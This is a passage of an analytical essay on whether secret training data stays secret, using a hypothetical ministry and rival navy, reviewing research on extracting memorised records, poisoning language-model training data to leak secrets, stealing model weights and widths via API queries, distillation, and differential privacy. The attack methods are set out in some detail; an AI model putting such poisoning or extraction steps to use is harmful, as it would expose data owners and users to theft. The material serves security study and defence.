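Furukawa and Oprea found those 120 questions by comparing the answers with the training set. The attacker would have had about 40,000 answers and no training set to compare them with. Language models invent convincing text, so a made-up name for an agent looks the same as a real one.

The definition of a match was also too loose for an adversary who needs exact details. For the mathematics set, a text counted as a match if it was at least 80% similar to the original, measured by how many characters someone would have to change. By that measure, "The frigate sails on Tuesday" is 93% similar to "The frigate sails on Thursday", so a match could still give the wrong day.

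Researchers have tried to solve the recognition problem with membership tests, which GPT-2's attackers used to choose their 1,800 texts. Al Sahili and colleagues compared eleven such tests. They had a 1.3-billion-parameter model write 20 continuations for each of 1,000 real openings, then used the tests to choose the one most likely to be genuine. The best combination was right about 51% of the time. Most of the sophisticated tests did no better than picking the continuation the model gave the highest probability.

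A further test helped to remove wrong continuations. With the threshold set to let through 5% of the wrong ones, the best method kept 41% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 continuations, of which 508 were right, it would keep about 208 right and 25 wrong, so 89% of those kept would be right. That share depends heavily on how common right continuations are to begin with. If only 20 of the 1,000 were right, the same filter would keep about 8 right and 49 wrong, and an attacker who trusted the ones kept would usually be mistaken.

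An attacker who sees only text cannot run these tests, but she could count how often each answer appears. A memorized number that the model produces 44% of the time will appear about 44 times in 100 answers, while random inventions will seldom repeat. But a model can also repeat a wrong answer, such as 123456789 whenever someone asks for a nine-digit number. Counting also helps little with a secret that has a probability of 0.002, because it would appear only about twice in 1,000 answers.

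If a copy of the text exists elsewhere, a long match can show that the model is reproducing its training data. A model wouldn't produce 100 words of *Harry Potter* by chance, so Ahmed and colleagues could be confident without seeing any company's training data. This method fails for a secret report because the attacker has no copy to compare with the output.

A rival intelligence service can check some of the model's output against its own records, because the ministry's reports are about the rival. Privacy researchers seldom consider this kind of confirmation. If the model's output describes a certain frigate sailing with a faulty radar, the rival's navy can look up whether it did. A true detail that never appeared in public would suggest that the ministry has a source on board, and the rival could start investigating the crew. The rival can't check the ministry's judgements or plans this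 way. A match could also be a coincidence, since a model that invents hundreds of plausible faults will occasionally describe a real one.

### Attackers who contribute training data

Some owners keep adding training data from sources they don't control, such as users' conversations. An attacker can then submit records that make the model leak other people's records. This attack, called poisoning, can help with both the steering problem and the recognition problem.

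In Furukawa and Oprea's attack, a malicious user submits ordinary questions with answers as training data. For each question, she adds a second record in which someone asks for a question on its topic and receives that same question in reply. The model learns from these pairs to respond to such requests with questions from its training data, including questions submitted by other people. With 100 poisoned records added to the 5,040 genuine ones, the share of questions that Qwen2.5-14B leaked almost word for word rose from 2.4% to 8.4%.

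For Llama-3.1-8B, the rate rose only from 2.3% to 2.8% on the same questions, but it tripled on a set of mathematics and coding questions. When the attacker could only chat with a model and hope that the owner would train on the conversations, the rate for Qwen2.5-14B reached 3.5%. The attack would have been hard for the owner to detect, because the poisoned records are sensible questions about the right subject. The best detector the researchers tried found 39% of the poisoned records, and most of the records it flagged were not poisoned.

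Al Mamun and colleagues targeted one chosen secret at a time. The attacker in their study knows that the training data contain a secret such as Alice's social security number, and knows how the sentence begins, but doesn't know the number. The attacker contributes about 100 decoy sentences with the same beginning and random wrong numbers. Before each decoy, the attacker adds a short string of tokens, calculated with their own similar model, so that ordinary training on the decoy lowers the probability of the wrong number when the string is absent. Training on the owner's genuine record raises the probability of the true number, which then stands out from its neighbours.

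In one test, the probability of the true number rose from 0.003 to 0.44. At 0.44, the formula for repeated queries gives the attacker a 94% chance of seeing the number within five tries, and she could recognise it because it appeared repeatedly. Across 100 secrets, the method's reported success rate on language models was 86% in the paper's introduction and as high as 100% in its detailed results. The attack hardly worked with 50 decoys, and it became weaker again with 500 or more.

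The conditions favoured the attacker, because the models trained on their data 20 times and the attacker's own model had the same design as the target. Training with differential privacy stopped the poisoned models from generating the secrets. But Al Mamun and colleagues report that an attacker who knew the model's exact loss on each candidate number could still identify the right one, unless training added enough noise to make the model much less useful.

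Outsiders could add text to a model's training data even if a ministry trains it only on its own analysts' reports, because intelligence reports quote intercepted messages. A rival that suspects its messages are being intercepted could send some that imitate the form of a record it wants to extract, and wait for them to enter the collection. The strings that Al Mamun and colleagues calculate could look like gibberish, so an analyst who summarised the messages would probably remove them, but they would remain in the data if the ministry trained on raw intercepts.

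### Ten thousand reports

Some lawyers expect the results about books to apply to confidential records. In *Verbatim Recall In LLMs*, an article on trade secrets, Tishler (2026) argues there is no reason to think confidential business information would be exempt from the mechanism in Liu and colleagues' study. She is right that the mechanism does not depend on copyright. But it may well depend on how often a text is repeated, and a company's confidential memo is unlikely to have circulated as widely as a popular novel like *Twilight*.

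Repeated fine-tuning can make up for this in a small collection. Al Sahili and colleagues fine-tuned two models with fewer than 2 billion parameters on 14,500 emails from the energy company Enron, plus 2,000 more that contained telephone numbers. They then queried the models once for each number, using the text that came before it as the prompt. Llama-3.2-1B gave the correct number for 34% of the emails that appeared once in the training set, and Qwen-2.5-1.5B for 45%. For emails that appeared five times, the figures were 74% and 94%.

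The result may overstate the danger to secret records. The Enron emails have been public for years, so the models may have been trained on some of them before fine-tuning. Extracting each number also required the exact text before it. A rival might have that text if a report quotes one of the rival's messages, or if every report introduces a source's telephone number with the same heading.

Governments sometimes publish documents with the sensitive words blacked out, which gives an attacker the surrounding text. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, Wang and Asokan (2026) tested what an attacker could do with such a copy. They used diffusion language models, which can fill gaps anywhere in a text instead of writing only from left to right. After fine-tuning on 10,000 Enron emails, one of these models correctly restored 40.5% of the blanked-out email addresses.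 An ordinary language model of similar size recovered 35.9% from the preceding text alone, and more when the attacker also used the words after the gap to choose between several candidates. If the ministry trains a model on the full version of a report and later releases a redacted one, a rival could ask the model to fill in the redacted words.

None of these experiments reproduces the rival's whole task. Furukawa and Oprea's attacker did not need the training text, but the researchers checked her results. Al Sahili and colleagues' attacker could estimate which numbers were genuine, but started with the real emails. Zhang and colleagues' attacker could, to some extent, both work without the training text and judge which results were genuine, but had access to the model's probabilities and targeted records made up of a few short fields. A rival who could see only the model's text output would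 have to extract a long report on an unknown subject from a model that had trained on it a handful of times, and then judge whether the result was genuine.

The ministry can run that experiment better than any outside researcher because it has the reports. It could give a red team the model and a list of subjects, ask for the passages the team believed to be genuine, and count how many actually came from the reports. It would also have to allow the team as many queries as all its users combined could send.

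## Whether a model's behaviour can be copied without its data

A rival navy that cannot extract any reports from the ministry's model may still want a copy of the model itself. The dataset took years of satellite photography and analysts' labelling, and the model makes that work useful. If the rival can build a ship recogniser that behaves the same way using only queries to the ministry's model, it gets much of the benefit of the secret dataset without seeing it. This is called model extraction, and it often relies on distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

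### How close a copy has to be

The most complete copy of a model has the same weights as the original. A copy with different weights can still give the same output for every input. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) calls this fidelity. The least demanding standard is accuracy, which a copy meets if it does a particular task as well as the original.

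A model with the same weights as another will produce the same outputs, but so can a model with different weights. For example, swapping two units inside a neural network, along with all their connections, changes none of its outputs. An attacker who sees only outputs can therefore recover the weights only up to rearrangements of this kind.

Equal accuracy is a much weaker result than agreement with the original model. Two ship recognisers that each name 90% of new pictures correctly would disagree about 20% of them if they made their mistakes on different pictures. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) point out in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* that a copy can even do the task better than the original and still match it poorly.

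A navy that only wants to recognise ships might be able to train an accurate model on its own pictures, but to hide from the ministry's model it needs a copy that makes the same mistakes, at least on the ships it plans to disguise.

### Solving for the weights

For a simple model, an attacker can calculate the weights directly. Suppose a model estimates the probability p that a vessel is a warship from two measurements, each on a scale from 0 to 1: the height of its radar mast (x₁) and the share of its deck that carries cargo (x₂). A logistic model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds a constant b, and converts the total into a probability:

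p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + b))

Here w·x is short for w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Rearranging the formula gives

ln(p / (1 − p)) = w·x + b

The attacker chose x and the model returned p, so only the weights and b are unknown. With d measurements there are d + 1 unknowns, and each query gives one linear equation. She needs only d + 1 queries, or three in this example, provided that no equation follows from the others.

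| Mast x₁ | Cargo x₂ | Probability p | ln(p / (1 − p)) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | b = 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.731 | 1 | w₁ = 1 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.119 | −2 | w₂ = −2 |

She can now predict every other answer without asking. For a ship with a tall mast and a full deck, the total is 1 − 2 = −1, which gives a probability of 26.9%.

Tramèr and colleagues trained logistic models on public datasets, then copied them using only queries. Each copy took 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and every copy gave the same label as its original on all the inputs they tested. At the prices Google charged then, such an attack would have cost less than 10 cents.

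The number of queries needed to copy the model did not depend on the size of its training set. A logistic model with two measurements has three unknowns whether its owner trained it on two hundred records or two million. An adversary could copy such a model with a few dozen queries, even if its owner had spent years collecting the secret data.

Rounding the probabilities offers limited protection. If the ministry rounded its answers to the nearest percent, the attacker in the example would calculate weights of 0.99 and −1.99 instead of 1 and −2. She would lose more precision with very confident answers, because an output of 99% could stand for any total between 4.2 and 5.3. But she could choose inputs that produce less confident answers.

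Neural networks also have unknown weights, but their equations are not linear, so the attacker has to train a model of the same design until its outputs match the answers she has collected. Tramèr and colleagues did this for a small network with 2,225 unknowns. After 11,125 queries, their copy agreed with the original on more than 99.9% of tested inputs.

The ministry's ship recogniser has a billion weights. If it returns scores for 20 classes that add up to 100%, each answer gives the attacker 19 new numbers. She would then need about 53 million queries just to have as many equations as unknowns. An insider with ten thousand queries would have 190,000 equations. No one has a practical way to solve such a system for a large language model, either. According to Carlini and colleagues, earlier methods of near-exact recovery depend on features of small networks that language models lack, and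 on more precise outputs than commercial services provide.

### When the owner returns only labels

An owner can make the calculation harder by withholding the probabilities. In the two-measurement example, the model would then return only "warship" or "not a warship". The attacker would learn from each label which side of the dividing line a ship is on, but not how far it is from the line.

She can find the line by searching for the point where the label changes. The model labels a tall-masted ship with an empty deck a "warship", but not one with a full deck. She tries a half-full deck, then keeps halving the interval that contains the change. Ten queries narrow it to about a thousandth of the scale. A second search with a different mast height gives her another point, which is enough to determine the line. The two searches take about 20 queries instead of three.

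She still can't work out the scale of the weights from the labels. Weights of 10 and −20 would draw the same line as 1 and −2, but would make the model far more confident about ships on either side of it. Her copy might therefore give the wrong probabilities even though its labels would be right.

For the models that Tramèr and colleagues tested, searching for the line took about 2,050 queries on average, 50 times as many as solving the equations. They also tried a method that needs fewer queries, in which the attacker trains a rough copy, finds the inputs where the copy's predictions are least certain, gets the original model's labels for them, and trains again. With 827 queries on average, this produced copies that matched the original on more than 99% of tested inputs. Withholding the probabilities therefore considerably increased the number of queries needed, but would not have stopped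 an insider with ten thousand queries.

### Where the attacker gets her inputs

An attacker who wants to copy a model that classifies pictures needs pictures to send it. The ministry might hope that a rival without a comparable collection could not find suitable ones.

Papernot, Jha and colleagues showed in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) that a very small collection of inputs can be enough to copy a model's behaviour. For a model that reads handwritten digits, the attacker starts with about ten pictures of each digit. She asks the target model to label them and trains a substitute on the results. Then she uses the substitute's weights to work out which small changes to each picture would most affect the substitute's output, makes those changes, and asks the target to label the new pictures. Each round doubles her collection, so 100 pictures become 6,400 after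 six rounds.

When the researchers sent the target random noise instead of these pictures, their substitutes failed to learn. But the starting pictures did not have to come from the same source as the owner's training data.

Later researchers copied models using inputs unrelated to the task. In *Knockoff Nets* (2019), Orekondy and colleagues did this with image classifiers. The ship recogniser has no class for a bowl of soup, so it might score a picture of one as 40% tanker and 25% ferry. Those scores show how the model responds to curves, edges and colours, even though they are useless for identifying ships. A copy that reproduces enough of them may also respond to ships in the same way. In *Thieves on Sesame Street!* (2020), Krishna and colleagues copied models that process text by sending them random sequences of words.

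Truong and colleagues showed in *Data-Free Model Extraction* (2021) that an attacker can copy a model without a collection of pictures. They trained a second model, called a generator, to produce pictures on which the copy and the original disagreed, then trained the copy on the original's answers to those pictures. The method needs many queries because the attacker also has to test how small changes to a picture affect the original's scores.

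These results weaken the argument that a rival without the ministry's pictures will train a worse substitute. The rival can use the ministry's own model to label whatever pictures it has, and those labels reflect what the model learned from the analysts. Realistic satellite pictures would still reduce the number of queries the rival needs, but a navy probably has enough pictures of its own ships.

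### Using a copy to fool the original

The attacker can use the weights in the two-measurement example to work out how to disguise a ship. A warship with a tall mast scores 1 − 2x₂, which falls below zero once cargo covers more than half its deck. If the attacker covered slightly more than half the deck with fake containers, the model would no longer classify the ship as a warship.

With larger models, the attacker can submit pictures that already fool her substitute model, as Dawn Song described. Papernot and colleagues tested this on models that three companies had trained for them and hosted online, using substitutes that learned only from the labels those models returned. The model hosted by MetaMind misclassified 84% of the altered pictures, Google's 89% and Amazon's 96%.

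The researchers designed their method to find the target's dividing lines with few queries, not to maximise the substitute's accuracy. A copy too poor to use as a ship recogniser could therefore be good enough for designing disguises. The copy also doesn't need to be the same type of model as its target. In *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016), neural networks and logistic models could act as substitutes for every type of model studied except decision trees, which classify an input by applying a series of tests to it.

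A substitute also leaves less for the ministry to log. The logs would show an unusual number of queries while the attacker builds the substitute, but none of the thousands of paint schemes she then tests on it.

However, the percentages are a poor guide to how well a navy would do. The researchers worked with simple images, such as handwritten digits, and could change any pixel. A navy can repaint a ship but cannot edit the satellite's picture of it, and the disguise has to work from several angles and in different light. The disguise might also fail if the ministry had retrained its model since the rival copied it.

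### Reading part of a secret design

An adversary can copy a model's behaviour without knowing how the model works inside, but queries can reveal some of its inner workings too. Amazon did not fully document how its service prepared data and trained models. Tramèr and colleagues guessed the missing details, tried to extract a model using each guess, and kept the guesses that produced a matching copy.

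In 2024, Carlini and colleagues recovered exact facts about commercial language models whose designs were secret. Before it chooses a token, a language model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-4 has about 100,000 tokens. The model's last layer computes these scores from a much shorter list of numbers, and the length of that list is the model's width. In symbols,

z = W·g

where g is the short list for a particular prompt, W is the table of weights in the last layer, and z is the long list of scores.

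Because every long list comes from a short one, the long lists cannot vary freely. Imagine a model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a width of two. An attacker sends it three prompts and sees these scores:

- (1, 0, 2, 1, 3)
- (0, 1, 1, −1, 2)
- (2, 1, 5, 1, 8)

The last list is twice the first plus the second, so it adds no new information. If every further list is also a mixture of the first two, the width must be two. For Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the researchers found that new lists stopped adding information after about 2,048 prompts. An attacker can also use the lists to recover the last layer, apart from an unknown mixing of its columns that no number of queries can resolve.

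Commercial services did not display all the scores. OpenAI's showed probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose. The researchers gave a bonus to four tokens at a time, which brought them into the visible five, and calculated their original scores by comparing them with the fifth. They repeated this until they had as many scores as they needed.

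| OpenAI model | Cost of finding the width | Cost of recovering the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| ada | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | $2 | $12 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI had given permission for the tests and confirmed the widths of 1,024 for ada and 2,048 for babbage. At its request, the researchers did not publish the widths of the GPT-3.5 models, and they did not extract those models' last layers. OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggested, among other measures, stopping users from combining the bonus with visible probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. The attack still works without visible probabilities, as long as the service allows the bonus.

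The width is useful to a competitor because it often indicates a model's total size. However, the researchers saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extract the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) reports that if the layer below passes its information through a bottleneck, the pattern of the scores can also reveal how narrow the bottleneck is. This gives away another detail of the design, but far less than the full set of weights.

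The ministry could easily avoid this particular attack, which works only when a model returns more scores than its width. The ship recogniser returns only 20. The language model that answers officers' questions has a much larger vocabulary, but it returns text without scores or bonuses. The attack is more useful as evidence that an owner should not count on keeping a design secret, because OpenAI and Google both exposed part of theirs through options that looked harmless.

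### Distillation of commercial models

Companies that sell access to language models now worry mainly about distillation, in which an attacker collects many answers from an expensive model and trains a cheaper one to imitate them. The attacker doesn't need the original model's output probabilities or weights, or a model of similar design, because the text of the answers serves as training data.

Anthropic claimed in 2026 that outsiders had used large numbers of accounts to distil its Claude models. *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (Diao, Gai and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company described campaigns aimed at a few valuable skills, including reasoning, coding and the use of software tools. OpenAI and Google also complained that year about distillation of their models. All three companies have a commercial interest in the subject, and outsiders cannot inspect the logs on which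 their claims rest. Even with the logs, outsiders could see who collected answers, but not how much a competitor's model improved as a result.

Diao and colleagues collected answers from Qwen3.5-397B, a large open model, and trained much smaller models on them. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 44% to 73%, and DeepSeek-Math-7B from 24% to 73%. The small models were tested without worked examples, so some of the gain may have come from learning how to present an answer.

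The benefits were much less clear in a benchmark of copying methods. *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of copying Llama-3.3-70B into a model with 8 billion parameters. The simplest method, training on the larger model's answers, produced a copy that averaged 60.7% on six tests after 100 queries, 61.1% after 1,000 and 60.5% after 10,000. Since a hundredfold increase in queries made almost no difference, the small model may already have had most of these skills. It had already been trained as an assistant, and the benchmark doesn't report its score before copying.

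The experiments differed in several ways that could explain the contrast. Diao and colleagues taught a narrow skill to models that were bad at it, while most queries in the benchmark were general requests from users. A rival that wants a ship recogniser is in a position more like that of Diao and colleagues, because its aim is narrow and general-purpose models are unlikely to know what the ministry's analysts know about its fleet.

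The benchmark also shows that a copy's accuracy and fidelity can differ widely. One method trained the copy on only the original's final answers. After 1,000 queries, that copy did as well on the tests as the one trained on full answers, but its responses were much less like the original's. It scored 0.07, compared with 0.34, on a scale where 1 means identical wording and 0 is typical of unrelated texts. Such a copy might satisfy a competitor who wants a good product, but someone who wants to predict how the original will respond would learn far less from it.

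### Defences against copying

Liu and colleagues also tested ten defences, and none worked against every method of copying. The target was a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, and each attack used 1,000 queries.

Some defences look for suspicious queries. In a test of three such detectors, two caught every batch from an attack that started with three questions and generated follow-ups from the answers. But when the attacker sent ordinary questions from a fixed list, no detector caught more than 5% of the batches. An attacker can therefore avoid detection by asking the kinds of question that other users ask. The detectors' false-alarm rates are uncertain because the researchers checked them on only four batches of innocent queries.

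Other defences alter the model's answers to make them less useful for training a copy. The largest effect was on the attack that uses follow-up questions, where one defence reduced the copy's average test score from 63.3% to 59.8%. The same defence slightly improved the copy made by another method. In every other case the score changed by about one percentage point or less. Honest users would also receive altered answers, so an owner would have to decide whether such a small obstacle to copying justified that.

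An owner can also try to prove afterwards that somebody copied the model. Three of the defences put a hidden statistical pattern, or watermark, into the model's answers and look for it in the suspected copy. The watermark often failed to carry over to the copy. In one case the detector found a watermark in a copy trained on answers that had none, and the probability of such a result by chance was supposedly about 1 in 40 million. An owner who trusted that figure could have falsely accused somebody of training on watermarked answers.

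The last defence measures how often the original and the suspected copy give the same answers to 508 multiple-choice questions. Unrelated models scored higher than real copies in 10 of 12 comparisons. Three of the four "unrelated" models came from the same Qwen family as the original, which may explain some of the high scores, but a court would need a test that could distinguish a copy from another model in the same family.

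Attackers can try to remove a watermark by rewording the answers before training a copy on them. Liu and colleagues translated the answers into French and back. This weakened one of the watermarks, but the copy's average score fell from 58% to 49%. Watermarks may therefore have some use even when attackers can remove them, because removal can damage the copy.

Diao and colleagues designed a defence against distillers who spread their queries over many accounts. Because a language model's answers are partly random, a distiller who asks the same question from 50 accounts can collect 50 varied answers. Under this defence, the provider sorts questions by topic, counts how many each user has asked about each topic, and uses the topic and the count to set the random numbers behind the answer. For example, every user's fifth question about fractions draws on the same random numbers.

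One person with one account notices nothing, because each of her questions still gets fresh random numbers. But the distiller's 50 accounts now return answers that are much more alike. In the simplest version of the method, which ignores topics, the mathematics is straightforward. If K accounts each collect T independent answers, the gap between the copy's performance on its training data and on new data shrinks roughly in proportion to

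1 / √(K × T)

If all the accounts receive the same T answers, the gap shrinks only in proportion to 1 / √T. With 50 accounts, the gap would be about seven times as large (√50 ≈ 7.1) as it would be if each account received T different answers.

The experiments showed a smaller effect. The table gives the percentage of problems that each small model solved before training, after training on ordinary answers, and after training on answers with shared random numbers. MATH is a harder set of mathematics problems, and HumanEval tests programming. The last column gives the share of the improvement from ordinary answers that remained under the defence.

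| Test and small model | Before | Ordinary answers | With the defence | Improvement that remained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Llama-3.1-8B | 43.6% | 73.4% | 62.7% | 64% |
| GSM8K, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 23.7% | 73.2% | 60.1% | 74% |
| MATH, Llama-3.1-8B | 13.5% | 28.2% | 22.5% | 61% |
| MATH, DeepSeek-Math-7B | 6.2% | 32.7% | 27.6% | 81% |
| HumanEval, Qwen2.5-7B | 56.7% | 72.0% | 65.2% | 56% |

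The defence made distillation less effective, but the copies still made more than half the gains they would have made without it. An attacker who worked out how the provider groups questions could also send all the similar ones from a single account, where the answers would be independent again. So many similar questions might make that account easier to detect.

This defence would do little for the ministry. Its ship recogniser always returns the same scores for the same picture, so there is no randomness to control. The ministry also issues its own accounts, which makes it much harder for a rival to obtain hundreds of them. The ministry has more reason to worry about one officer who sends ordinary-looking pictures over several months, which resembles the attacks that the detectors missed.

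### What a copy leaves out

A copy does not normally contain the original's training records. The attacker who solved the two-measurement model has three numbers, and many different collections of ships could have produced them. When she copies a larger model, she trains the copy on her own pictures and the original's answers. The copy will contain a report the original memorized only if some of the report's text appeared in those answers.

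Some models are exceptions because they use training records in their calculations, so anyone who recovers the model recovers the records too. Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this with a kernel logistic model, which classifies an input by comparing it with stored training examples. They built one that stored 20 pictures of handwritten digits, solved for all its unknowns, and obtained recognisable versions of the pictures. No major online service offered this type of model at the time, and the ministry could avoid the problem by choosing a different type.

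Copying a model can also reveal something about its training data as a whole. Amazon's service divided each numerical input into ranges that held equal numbers of training records. To copy a model, Tramèr and colleagues had to find the boundaries of those ranges, and so learned how the data were distributed. If the developers of a ship recogniser divided vessel lengths this way, a rival who copied it might learn that half the vessels in the training data were shorter than 90 metres.

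Wang and Luan warn that an attacker can use a copy of a model to recover data, and Tramèr and colleagues measured how much a copy can help. They used model inversion to reconstruct faces from a model that recognised 40 people. Attacking the original directly would have taken about 800,000 queries for all 40 faces. Copying it took about 41,000, and running the inversion on the copy required no more. The reconstructed faces looked the same as those obtained using the original's weights. For a single face, however, the direct attack needed only about 20,600 queries, roughly half as many as copying the model.

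A copy of the ship recogniser would probably be less useful than the original for membership inference. The original is more confident about the pictures it was trained on, and the copy would reproduce that extra confidence only if the rival had happened to query the original with those pictures. The copy would much more readily learn general patterns, such as the analysts' discovery that a certain radar mast indicates a new missile.

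The rival would also have trouble maintaining its copy. When a new class of frigate appears, the ministry can add pictures of it to the collection and retrain. Its analysts can also check the original images to find out why the model confuses two types of ship. The rival has only the model's past answers, so it would have to obtain its own pictures of the frigate or copy the ministry's model again.

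## Whether limits on training and access can contain the leak

Hiding a dataset controls who can open the files, but not what a model learns from them or what users can ask the model. A third view is that secrecy protects the records only if the owner also enforces limits on training and queries. Feldman holds a version of this view, since he relies on four safeguards to make memorization manageable.

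The ministry could limit how much each record affects the weights, which records go into which model, what the model returns, and how often each officer may query it. Of these measures, only differential privacy, which limits each record's effect, mathematically bounds what an attacker can learn about a record from the model.

### How private training works

Suppose the ministry could train its model twice, once on the full dataset D and once on a dataset D′ that lacks one picture. Training involves random choices, so either run could produce many different models. A training procedure M is differentially private if, for every set S of possible models,

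Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

and the same holds with D and D′ swapped. This means that one picture can't make any outcome much more likely or much less likely. Marek, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Empirical Privacy Protection for Adaptations of Large Language Models*, explain that ε controls how much the results can differ, while δ is the probability that the guarantee fails. If both were zero, the picture would have no effect on the model.

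Engineers do this by changing the training step. They calculate each record's step separately and shorten any that exceeds a fixed limit, which is called clipping. Then they add up the steps, add random noise in proportion to the limit, and move the weights by the result. Suppose the limit is 1 and three pictures would move a weight by 0.3, 0.5 and 9.0. Clipping leaves the first two unchanged and cuts the third to 1.0. The third picture, perhaps the only one of a new submarine, then supplies 56% of the total movement before noise is added, down from 92%.

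With only three pictures, noise large enough to hide the submarine would also hide everything else. With hundreds of thousands of pictures, the changes to the model that many pictures share add up to far more than the noise, while no single picture can contribute more than the limit. *VaultGemma* (2025) reports that Google used about 518,000 pieces of text for each step of training its language model.

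The guarantee applies to the weights, and *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) states that later processing preserves it. An attacker can therefore send ten million queries or steal the model file without weakening the guarantee. *PAC-Private Autoregressive Generation* (2026) sees a mismatch between protecting the weights and deploying a language model whose users see only its outputs. But a ministry that fears theft has good reason to want a guarantee that also covers the weights.

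### What the guarantee means for membership inference

Suppose a rival wants to know whether a certain picture was in the training data. It studies the model in any way it likes and then answers yes or no. Let S be the set of all models that would lead it to answer yes. If the picture was in the data, the chance of a yes is Pr[M(D) ∈ S], which is the true positive rate. If the picture was missing, the chance of a yes is Pr[M(D′) ∈ S], which is the false positive rate. Putting these into the definition gives

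true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

*That which we call private* (2019) applies the same bound to every possible test for a record, so the bound also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet. The table shows what the bound allows when δ is small enough to ignore.

| ε | e^ε | Most members detectable at a 0.1% false positive rate | How far a 50% suspicion can rise |
|---|---|---|---|
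| 0.1 | 1.1 | 0.11% | 52% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 0.27% | 73% |
| 2 | 7.4 | 0.74% | 88% |
| 5 | 148 | 15% | 99.3% |
| 8 | 2,981 | No useful limit | 99.97% |

At ε = 2 and a false positive rate of 0.1%, no attack could match the 8.4% of training images that LiRA detected on ordinary CIFAR-10 models. If a rival tested a catalogue of a million pictures, 1,000 of which the ministry had used, it would correctly flag at most about seven of those 1,000, along with 999 false alarms. At ε = 8 the formula gives a ceiling of 298%, which is no limit at all, but at a false positive rate of 0.001% the ceiling falls to about 3%.

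An owner can also use the formula to check whether private training worked. If an attack reliably detects 5% of members at a false positive rate of 0.1%, then ε must be at least ln 50, or about 3.9, even if the owner believes it is lower. *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice* (2026) uses this relationship to audit differential privacy libraries, where a programming error could void the guarantee unnoticed.

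### Facts that appear in many records

Suppose ten of the ministry's reports describe the same agent. Removing one report leaves nine, so a guarantee about one report gives the agent much weaker protection. For k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε). With ε = 2 and ten reports, it rises from 7.4 to about 485 million. To protect the agent as well as ε = 2 protects a single report, the ministry would need ε = 0.2 for each report. *Tight End-to-End Accounting for Differentially Private Synthetic Data* (2026) describes the same effect for a simple count, where the owner needs K times as much noise to give the same guarantee to a person who contributes K records.

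The other parameter, δ, can worsen even faster. *From One Query to Many* (2026) works through an example with ε = 10 and δ = 0.0001 for each document. For a person with two documents, δ becomes 2.2. Since δ is a probability, a value above 1 guarantees nothing. These conversions are worst cases that hold for any private method, and analyzing a particular method may give a better result.

The owner could merge everything about one person into a single record. But an intelligence report may name five people, each of whom appears in other reports, so merging could soon combine half the collection into one record.

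Even one report can count as several records. VaultGemma's guarantee, with ε of at most 2, covers a sequence of 1,024 tokens. A 12-kilobyte report has roughly 2,700 tokens, so it would span at least three sequences. The factor for the whole report would then rise from 7.4 to about 400. Google's engineers also sampled some documents up to seven times and counted each copy separately.

Differential privacy gives no useful protection to facts about the whole collection. If 500 pictures show the same port, the model will be good at recognising ships there even without any one picture. Josyula Rao pointed out this gap at the 2018 workshop that Casola and Ali summarised. A property inference attack could therefore reveal that the ministry watches the port even if its model has a very low ε. To hide all 500 pictures as well as ε = 2 hides one, the ministry would need ε = 0.004 for each picture.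 That would require so much noise that the model would learn very little about ships.

### Tests of privately trained models

*How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (2025) argues that differential privacy's guarantee becomes meaningless unless ε is small, and that a small ε makes the data much less useful. But ε describes the worst case, and *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) points to a growing body of work that measures how well actual attacks do at different values of ε.

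*Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (Noor, Lyu and Jiang, 2026) tested whether an attacker could extract email addresses and telephone numbers from four small models. The researchers put 800 of these secrets into the fine-tuning data, repeating each between 1 and 50 times. The attacker knew the text before each secret and could only query the models. The researchers compared ordinary fine-tuning with clipping alone and with full private training at ε = 5. The table also shows accuracy on MNLI, which tests whether a model can tell if one sentence follows from another. Guessing scores about 33%.

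| Model | Copies of each secret | Extracted after ordinary training | Clipping only | Private training | MNLI accuracy, ordinary and private |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 20 | 94.7% | 38.7% | 0% | 79%, 47% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 10 | 88.1% | 40.8% | 0% | 87%, 74% |
| Gemma-3-1B | 50 | 61.7% | 83.3% | 0% | 75%, 58% |
| VaultGemma-1B | 50 | 45.8% | About 45% | 0% | 54%, 32% |

Clipping alone was unreliable, and for Gemma-3-1B it made extraction easier at 50 copies. With noise added, the attacker recovered nothing from any model at any number of copies. In these tests, private training protected repeated secrets far better than its formal guarantee, which weakens from ε = 5 for one copy to ε = 250 for fifty.

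VaultGemma leaked nearly half of the most repeated secrets after ordinary fine-tuning, even though Google had trained the original model privately. Private training protects only the data used in it, so a ministry that downloads a privately trained model and fine-tunes it in the usual way gets no protection for its own reports.

An insider might also query the model more times than the attacker in this study did. Noor and colleagues sampled ten answers for each secret, or 96,000 in all across the four models and three training runs, and none contained the secret. If each answer had a 1 in 100,000 chance of containing it, they would still have had a good chance of seeing nothing. At that rate, an insider who queried the model 10,000 times for one secret would have about a 10% chance of seeing it, although she would still have to recognise it.

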